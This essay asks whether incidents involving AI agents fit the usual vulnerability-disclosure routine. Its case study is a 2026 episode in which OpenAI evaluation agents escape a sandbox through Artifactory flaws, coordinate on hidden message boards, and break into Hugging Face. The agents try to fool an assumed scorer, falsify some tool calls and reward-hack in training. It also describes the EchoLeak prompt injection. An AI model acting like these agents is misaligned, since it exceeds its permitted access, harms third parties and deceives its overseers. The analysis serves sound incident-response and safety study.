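# Should security incidents involving AI agents be handled like ordinary software vulnerabilities?

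## How software vulnerabilities are handled, and the case for treating AI agents the same way

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program, or in how its owner has set it up, that attackers can exploit, for example to read private data, take over machines or shut down services. Since the late 1980s, software makers, independent researchers and governments have developed a common routine for handling vulnerabilities. Whoever finds one tells the maker privately, then publishes it once the maker has a fix. The routine is based on the assumption that every program has vulnerabilities, and security professionals judge a maker largely by how quickly and openly it deals with them.

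That routine may not suit AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Carrier Management, 2026). That was a security incident, an event that breaks security or does harm, whether or not a vulnerability played a part. Whether agent developers should answer for such incidents as software makers answer for ordinary flaws depends on what the routine is and why it works.

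### The life of a vulnerability

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases, from discovery to deployment.

Suppose a researcher feeds thousands of damaged image files to a photo viewer, and one of them crashes it. The researcher investigates and finds that a carefully built image could make the viewer run commands of the sender's choosing. The researcher writes to the maker in private, usually with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has written a guide for makers with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security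 Researchers* (2026), advises makers to publish a policy on how to report flaws, to answer reports within a set time such as two or three business days, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Both sides keep the flaw secret for an agreed period while the maker prepares a fix.

The maker's analysts then try to reproduce the crash. If they succeed, they must decide how urgent the flaw is, and a common starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They judge how an attacker would reach the program, whether the attack needs a password or some action by the user, and how much the attacker could then read, change or disable. CVSS converts these judgements into a score from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, the photo viewer's flaw would typically score 7.8, because the attacker can do whatever the user can do, but only if the user opens the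 file. CVE Intelligence (2026), a site that charts vulnerability data, gives the usual bands, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. The score measures how bad an attack would be, but not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

The flaw then gets an entry in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. The identifier is a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-26980, and it lets a hospital's IT department and an antivirus company be sure they are talking about the same flaw. Many makers assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Others can ask MITRE, a US non-profit, which will also accept a request from the researcher if the maker refuses or cannot be reached. A record can be reserved, published or rejected, as three members of the CVE Board explain in *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode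 of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. It can also carry a tag that marks it as disputed, because makers and researchers do not always agree that a given behaviour is a flaw.

The repair, called a patch, is often small. In the photo viewer it might be a few lines that check whether an image's stated size matches the data in the file. CISA and its partners recommend that the maker show the patch to the researcher, who can check that it fixes the flaw. They also recommend that the maker's programmers look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product. The maker then publishes an advisory describing the flaw, its severity and the fix. The agencies discourage silent fixes, in which a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because users are far less likely to install an update when they do not know what it is for.

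A published patch protects only the users who install it. A company that runs its software on its own servers can often update every customer quickly, but fixing a camera or a thermostat may require new firmware or even a replacement device. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw. Google's security analysts think that criminals may now be using AI to make this comparison. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, they attribute the rise in attacks during 2026 mainly to fast exploitation of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the maker when attackers first use them).

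### Why the profession stopped asking for flawless software

Software makers try to remove flaws before they sell a product, but they cannot test every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a billion pairs every second would need about 10^22 years to test them all, and a real program also takes in images, network traffic and the output of other programs, in any order. Testers can therefore try only a sample of inputs, and even if every test passes, the untested inputs may still trigger flaws.

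Formal verification goes further. An engineer writes down precisely what a program must do, then proves mathematically that the code does it for every input. But the proof covers only the properties the engineer wrote down, and it holds only if the engineer's assumptions about everything else are true. An encryption routine proven to always return the right answer may still leak the secret key through the time it takes to run, because nobody stated a property about time. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, undermined an assumption about the hardware. Programs with no error in their own code could leak data because the chip carried out instructions ahead of time and left traces.

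CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) starts from this premise: "Software and software-based products have vulnerabilities." If every maker ships flaws, the presence of one does not show that a maker was careless. Security professionals look instead at how the maker responds to the report, which is better evidence of how careful it is.

Security professionals have never excused every flaw. CISA and its partners point software makers to MITRE's 2007 list of "unforgivable" vulnerabilities, which are mistakes so familiar that a competent team should not make them. They also ask that senior managers be told when the same class of mistake keeps recurring. Professionals accept that all software has bugs, but they forgive only the flaws that reasonable care would have missed, and then they look at the response. Applying this rule to AI agents requires somebody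 to decide what reasonable care would have caught.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

Organised response to security incidents goes back to the night of 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Morris meant only to measure the size of the network, but a mistake in the code made the program spread far faster than he intended. Within hours it had reached some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and slowed them until they were useless. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) retells the episode in detail. Administrators at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere, mostly strangers to one another, took the program apart overnight and shared what they learned through whatever channels still worked.

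They succeeded only because the right people happened to be able to reach each other. Five days later, officials and researchers met to review the incident and concluded that somebody needed to be in charge. This led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon, now CERT/CC, which began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security. Building similar teams elsewhere, and getting them to trust each other with sensitive reports, took about another fifteen years.

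People disagreed at the time about whom to blame, and the disagreement matters for AI agents. One newspaper reader found it ironic that software vendors should condemn Morris for using holes they had shipped. A Cornell commission accepted that Morris probably did not intend the chaos, but found that he had built the program with "reckless disregard" for the consequences. It also observed that computing culture then had no clear norms for reporting flaws. There were two parties to judge, the makers of the weak software and the person who had let a program loose on it, and the routine that grew out of 1988 deals with the makers.

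### The scale in 2026

That routine now handles a very large number of vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In February, FIRST, an international association of response teams, had forecast around 60,000 for the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search code.

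A doubling of CVEs does not mean that the danger has doubled, because these figures count records, and organisations keep records differently. For example, Linux's developers began assigning their own identifiers in February 2024 and went on to give them to thousands of routine bug fixes, according to Epoch AI (2026).

Attackers exploit very few published flaws. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had added 1,363 entries to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that year, equal to about 1.4% of the year's published CVEs. The firm calculates this percentage by dividing the number of flaws newly found to be under attack in a period (495 in the first half of 2026) by the number of CVEs published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen since because publication has grown much faster than exploitation, by 45% against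 10% in the latest half-year. Attacks often come months or years after publication, so the share of 2026's flaws that are exploited may still rise. Counts also differ between organizations. Google's analysts counted only 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Garrity found that, for vulnerabilities that are exploited, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Defenders can no longer keep up by working through the catalogue from the highest severity score down. In June, CISA told US federal agencies to set their priorities instead by whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether anybody is already attacking the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control it would yield. In the worst case, an agency has three days to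 apply the fix.

These numbers help explain why people can live with flawed software. Most flaws never hurt anyone, and a patch fixes the ones that might. But the 1.4% also reflects what attackers with limited time have found worth attacking, so it could change if agents made attacks much easier. The evidence so far does not show this happening to flaws that AI has found. Of the 1,061 that Garrity traced, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

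### The argument for treating AI agents the same way

Anyone who accepts the practice described above has the makings of an argument about AI agents. In numbered form it runs:

1. All software has flaws, and no feasible amount of testing or proof removes them all.
2. The existence of a flaw is therefore no reason to condemn a developer. What counts is how the developer finds, repairs and discloses flaws.
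3. AI agents are software.
4. So people should judge the developers of AI agents by their response to flaws and incidents, and not by the fact that these occur.

This is a reconstruction. Several people and organisations defend parts of it, but none of those named here asserts the whole.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, comes closest. Its commentary on the July intrusion uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". Perrow argued in 1984 that complex technological systems will produce accidents even under flawless management. On this view, society should expect incidents with agents, learn from them, build its capacity to respond, and be wary of banning whole categories of experiment. This advice concerns public policy and does not absolve the company that ran the experiment. Perrow also drew a different lesson, as the commentary acknowledges.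 He argued that if accidents are inevitable, society might redesign some technologies or give them up.

The third premise has more direct support. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming AI systems, which means attacking them on their owners' behalf to find weaknesses, is a branch of ordinary security testing. Their reason is that most AI systems consist of a model wrapped in many layers of conventional software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. They also present the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and rules. They reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do. This reply is persuasive as long as there is an attacker. They also mention a case without one, in which an agent acts against its developers' intentions and the software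 itself becomes the adversary. They judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk in 2025 but might matter more as agents became more capable.

US policy also leans toward this approach. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for building AI incidents into existing response doctrine. Robert Saul, who manages a response team at Amazon Web Services, was more guarded in a talk abstract published by NIST (2026). He called the traditional framework proven but said each of its phases "requires rethinking" when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

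Experience has also led CERT/CC's staff to conclude that the usual model, in which the vendor is the party best placed to repair the flaw, may not suit some AI problems. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness shared by all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Slightly altered inputs can make any of these classifiers give wrong answers. CERT/CC then had to work out whom to notify, but the mathematicians behind the method had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

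AI agents are software, and all software has flaws, but that isn't enough to show that we should judge makers by how they respond to those flaws. The conclusion also depends on two facts about ordinary software, which are that a maker can usually remove a flaw once it knows about it and that most flaws do no damage before then. Incidents involving agents are not all of one kind, so it would be a mistake to assume that both facts hold for every one.

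### What an agent is, and three kinds of incident

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with conventional software, often called scaffolding, which gives the model a goal and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page or run a command, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. The developer does not write out these steps in advance, and the loop can repeat hundreds of times before anyone looks at it. The developer does decide which tools the agent has, what permissions come with them, and whether the agent runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching other systems.

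Things can go wrong in three ways, which call for separate treatment:

- (a) The conventional software around the agent contains a flaw, and an attacker uses it.
- (b) An attacker manipulates the agent itself into doing something harmful.
- (c) The agent breaks into something without anyone having told it to.

Incidents of type (a) are already common. Garrity's list for the first half of 2026 includes 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products. One of those products is LangFlow, a tool for building agents and automated workflows. Attackers used two catalogued flaws to get in, collected passwords and access keys, and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. None of this depended on how a model behaves. The flaws have CVE numbers and programmers can patch the code, so the argument above applies to them as it would to a photo viewer.

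Type (b) still involves an attacker, but the weakness is at least partly in the model. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them instead of its user's. An agent with access to a mailbox might forward private letters to a stranger this way. This can happen even when all the scaffolding code works as its programmers intended. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and they advise defenders to add layers of protection around the model instead. They add that conventional security has a few such cases too, including Spectre. The analogy with ordinary vulnerabilities is therefore weaker for type (b), but it still holds.

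Type (c) has no attacker. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency officially defined it in October in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. They call it a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act, which distinguishes type (c) from type (b). The July intrusion is the leading example of type (c). The agencies base their advice on NIST's standard cybersecurity framework, but attribute what is new in these incidents mainly to the systems' autonomy and their skill at breaking into computers.

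When an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, it will often exploit an ordinary vulnerability, which may be in a third party's software. The software's maker can confirm the vulnerability, score it, give it a CVE number and ship a patch without anyone examining the agent or the decision to run it. The agent's developer is then in the position of Robert Morris, who released the 1988 worm, rather than that of the vendors whose software the worm exploited.

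## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what patching fixed and what it did not

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment through flaws in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. This put OpenAI in Morris's position. It had had a warning on 5 July, when it discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal servers. Its staff largely followed the routine for software vulnerabilities. They closed the hole, reported it privately to the software's maker and restarted the tests. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were using it to reach the internet again. The incident is therefore a good test of whether a developer can patch a flaw and carry on when its own agents exploited it.

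The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do). Each task names a vulnerability in a program, and the agent must build a working attack that uses it. To prove that the attack works, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a secret piece of data on the target machine. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most a model can do.

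The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. But they needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet on request. OpenAI ran its own Artifactory server, which had internet access. Thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared this server.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.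 OpenAI invited them to study what its agents had done.

### The warnings before 7 July

Agents began misusing Artifactory during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, so the task was unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

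On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unreported flaw to give themselves administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was probing other machines. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

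OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. Once they had traced the alert to the test, they may have thought it needed no further explanation, because a test that asks agents to attack software will naturally set off alarms about attacks.

The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Their traffic overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other unauthorised changes. This time they quickly took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and they had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. They blocked the vulnerable functions and stopped giving new jobs the shared login that the agents had exploited. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

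OpenAI handled the software flaw well. It repaired its server within hours of discovering the compromise and told the maker within about a day. But the leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board, or did not see why it mattered, even though on-call responders had seen it more than a week earlier.

OpenAI's decision to launch more agents fell short even by the ordinary standards of computer security, which treat a patch as only one part of responding to a break-in. If the intruder had been a person, a competent security team would have closed the hole and also tried to find out who had got in and how to keep them out. OpenAI already knew that the intruders were agents in its own evaluation, and two days after finding the damage it launched tens of thousands more of them.

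### From Artifactory to Hugging Face

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website. The rebuilt server had been running for 47 hours, and the earliest of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started only about three hours earlier. According to OpenAI, the agents got out through a separate Artifactory flaw that was also previously unknown.

The rebuild had erased the old message board, but by the end of the day agents had set up new ones in another part of Artifactory. The agent that started the busiest board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to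 others.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July agents uploaded a dataset that exploited a weakness in how Hugging Face processes uploads, and the site's servers returned confidential information. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, and about 700 took part in total. Agents took part even though they described the attack in their written reasoning as unethical and outside their task.

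The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download.

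The attack had largely subsided before either company stopped it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to a system of autonomous agents, but the company did not know which model they ran on. By then it had closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters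 blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that the attack had come from OpenAI.

An unrelated alarm led investigators to the answer. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its own network, where agents were again breaking into Artifactory and the machines around it. Some of these agents ran on another internal model. They had found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to make themselves administrators. In a separate run, agents took over a machine through CVE-2026-53362, a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched there. None of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

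While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. The companies realised they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI had first noticed a problem 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet, which was six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

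Published accounts differ on the attack's size and duration. Hugging Face's disclosure refers both to tens of thousands of automated actions and to a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later, fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The true number may be higher, because this count covers only actions that investigators could reconstruct. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals in *Anatomy* and gets 17,613. It also explains the confusion about duration, on which Hugging Face later corrected its wording. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. Before that, they worked from a machine they had taken over elsewhere.

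### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of unsolvable tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's tests no model had solved 198 of them, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents may have gone to the board because they were failing, since an agent that solves its task has no reason to look for help. But an agent that fails also works for longer, which gives it more time to find the board by accident. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed each agent, so both explanations may be partly right.

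A target program that no model has solved is not necessarily impossible to attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym team thinks 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the named vulnerability, well above the 22% that no model had solved. That estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some of the flags by other means.

Training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If a model earns the score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, the process strengthens the cheating. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later reviewed part of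 a training run behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions to their tasks, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that most were looking for information about how ExploitGym scores answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI did not run such a check, and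 the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had generated.

Several flaws could be called the bug behind this attack, including the broken tasks, the rewards in training and the shared server. Fixing any one of them might have prevented the attack, but it's much less clear that the same fix would have prevented a later one, since the agents had already tried to get around OpenAI's restrictions in May, on quite different tasks.

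### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled the incident. Their report therefore cannot settle whether the on-call advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July was reasonable. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published or check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for the 93% figure and the findings about training.

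The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts are not fully reliable, because agents had been trying to deceive the scorer they assumed would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they cannot rule out better-hidden ones.

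Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was analysing. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, they say they were aware while drafting that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. The broad account of what the agents did is fairly secure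 because it is consistent with Hugging Face's own reconstruction. There is much less outside evidence about OpenAI's decisions.

### JFrog's patches

The ordinary routine worked for the flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI reported them privately, helped JFrog reproduce them and checked the patches. On 27 July, three weeks after the first report, JFrog published 13 CVE entries with the fixed versions. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that the release notes for one fixed version credit eight CVEs to OpenAI staff. JFrog updated its cloud customers and told those who run their own copy to upgrade.

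OpenAI gives a CVE number for only one of the Artifactory flaws it describes, CVE-2026-66384. Two other entries in JFrog's list of security advisories closely match OpenAI's descriptions.

| Flaw | What it allows | JFrog's rating | When agents used it | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 (matched by description) | An ordinary user can become an administrator | High | 26 June | 27 July |
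| CVE-2026-66384 (named by OpenAI) | A user can write data outside the intended storage area | Medium | From 9 July | 12 August |
| CVE-2026-65617 (matched by description) | A user with few rights can compromise the server through a package | High | 13 July | 27 July |

OpenAI does not identify the flaw that let agents back onto the internet on 8 July. Four of the entries from 27 July concern requests that Artifactory should not have sent, and any of the four might describe that flaw.

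JFrog rated CVE-2026-66384 "medium", which may be fair for a flaw that lets a user write data in the wrong place. But agents used it to replace trusted test software on the server with their own version, hoping that a target machine would run it and give them control. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Severity ratings like JFrog's treat each flaw separately, and OpenAI warns that agents can combine several weaknesses into an attack that nobody would foresee by looking at each one alone.

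JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the episode as a success for quick repair. It states that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but does not specify the event. If that was the compromise OpenAI discovered on 5 July, "fully patched" can only refer to the flaws known at that point, because agents kept using others until 13 July.

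The repair of 6 July worked. Agents did not regain administrator rights on the server until 13 July, and then they used a different flaw. But Artifactory had many other flaws. JFrog's list contains 43 entries for Artifactory published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with nine in the previous two and a half years. Agents may not have found all 43, and part of the increase may reflect people looking harder after the incident. Still, a defender who fixes flaws one by one is at a disadvantage against thousands of agents that can keep searching for days. Such a search takes a lot of computing power, at least for now. According to JFrog, the chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, equivalent to one AI chip running for about 340 years.

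On 28 August JFrog published CVE-2026-82329, a critical Artifactory flaw that is not among those in the table. It could let an outsider with network access become an administrator without logging in. *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), from the Canadian government's cybersecurity agency, the Cyber Centre, cites reports that attackers were exploiting it. Neither JFrog nor the Cyber Centre connects the attacks with OpenAI's agents. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, and on 11 September it added two more Artifactory flaws, for which JFrog had published fixes on 27 July and 12 August.

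### What happened to the agents' behaviour

The agents' behaviour has no CVE, and a new version of Artifactory could not fix it. When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, it removed a known flaw and deleted everything agents had written to one another. The rebuild did not change the research model, which had been in training during the weeks when agents had a message board and a way onto the internet. The agent that started the main new board did not know about the earlier ones, but came up with much the same idea. OpenAI thinks training had made the idea more likely, and its figures on communication between agents support this, though they don't prove it.

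It was also unclear at first who should deal with the behaviour. A team noticed the message board in May, the on-call staff noticed it in June, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its importance. A security engineer might reasonably leave a model's conduct in a test to researchers, who might in turn leave a compromised server to security. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has since promised to settle who must respond and who can stop a run.

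OpenAI had no patch for the model, so it withdrew the model instead. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. The withdrawal was still incomplete, and on 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family.

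OpenAI had never released the research model, so withdrawing it would have little effect on customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was already a public product. OpenAI argues for keeping it in use because customers get it with instructions and other safeguards that the test left out. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for coding agents could cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. That reduction depends on the instructions and software, so anyone who runs the model without them loses the benefit.

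The withdrawal did not deal with other models either. The agents that made themselves administrators on 19 July, using key material that earlier agents had left behind, ran on a different internal model. What they found on the server helped them, so the episode is only weak evidence of what that model would have done on a clean one. A company that uses Artifactory can check its version number against JFrog's list to see whether it has the fix, but a developer with another persistent model has no such list and would have to test the model to find out whether it behaves the same way.

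## Deciding what counts as a vulnerability in an AI agent

JFrog assigned CVE numbers to the flaws in Artifactory, but nobody has catalogued the tendency of OpenAI's agents to break through restrictions. The difference comes from the first decision in handling any report, which is whether it describes a vulnerability. If the maker decides that it does not, usually nobody scores the problem or assigns it an identifier, the finder gets no reward, and customers who watch the CVE catalogue never hear about it.

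A photo viewer that runs a stranger's commands clearly has a vulnerability, because no photo viewer should do that. Agents are harder to judge because they are meant to read text written by strangers and often to run commands. Whoever receives a vulnerability report about an agent has to work out which of its actions the owner would have allowed.

### The CVE programme's definition

The CVE programme's August 2024 rules for the organisations that assign identifiers define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. That means an attacker can read what should be secret, change what should stay as it is, or stop something from working. A second, broader clause covers any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy is one that nobody needed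 to write down, such as a rule against strangers reading the staff's email.

Under the same rules, assigners may not accept or refuse a report solely because of the type of technology, and AI is one of the examples in the rules. Assigners otherwise have a good deal of discretion, and the assigner is often the product's maker.

A flaw in the conventional software around an agent, such as those in LangFlow, meets this definition without difficulty.

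A manipulated agent can also meet the definition of a vulnerability if the attacker obtains something the owner would have refused. For example, text planted in a web page might make an agent forward private letters to someone who had no right to read them. An assigner would probably reject a report that the text only made the agent write its summary in rhyme, because the attacker influenced the model but gained nothing.

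An agent that breaks into a system without being told to is harder to classify. The system may well have a vulnerability, but nobody has exploited the agent itself, so the first clause of the definition does not obviously apply to it. The second clause mentions no attacker, so a model's tendency to leave its sandbox is arguably a behaviour that allows breaches of its operator's policy.

Even if an assigner accepted that argument, the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would be a poor candidate for a CVE entry, because the catalogue is for products that other people can obtain. GPT-5.6 Sol is public, so an entry for it is at least conceivable. But in preliminary experiments the tendency almost disappeared when the model ran with OpenAI's standard instructions and software, so how strongly the same version was affected would depend on how a customer ran it. CVE entries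 can cover flaws that appear only in certain configurations, but with ordinary software the maker can usually name the setting that matters.

The CVE entry would also do little for the people at risk. A hospital checks a CVE to see whether it needs to update something it runs. Hugging Face was not running OpenAI's agents and could not have changed their behavior by updating anything.

### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE number

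In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using its user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak.

The attacker emailed an employee of the target company instructions worded as if for a human reader, which helped them get past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. The employee did not have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot searched the mailbox and retrieved the attacker's email along with company documents. It then followed the planted instructions and put confidential information from those documents into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

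This flaw fits the first clause of the definition as well as any conventional one does. An outsider without an account could read confidential data, which no customer had agreed to. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, repaired it on its own servers, and told customers they had nothing to install. It said it knew of no customers whom attackers had harmed this way. The one-sentence CVE record describes the flaw as a form of command injection, in which a program treats data as an instruction. This family of weaknesses is much older than language models.

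EchoLeak was easy to classify partly because it depended on several ordinary components as well as the model. Copilot had to retrieve an outsider's email alongside confidential files, and the employee's software had to load a web address without asking for permission. A vendor can close such a route whether or not anyone can prevent prompt injection in general. The CVE therefore covers one route by which data could leave Copilot, and a different route to the same data would need its own entry.

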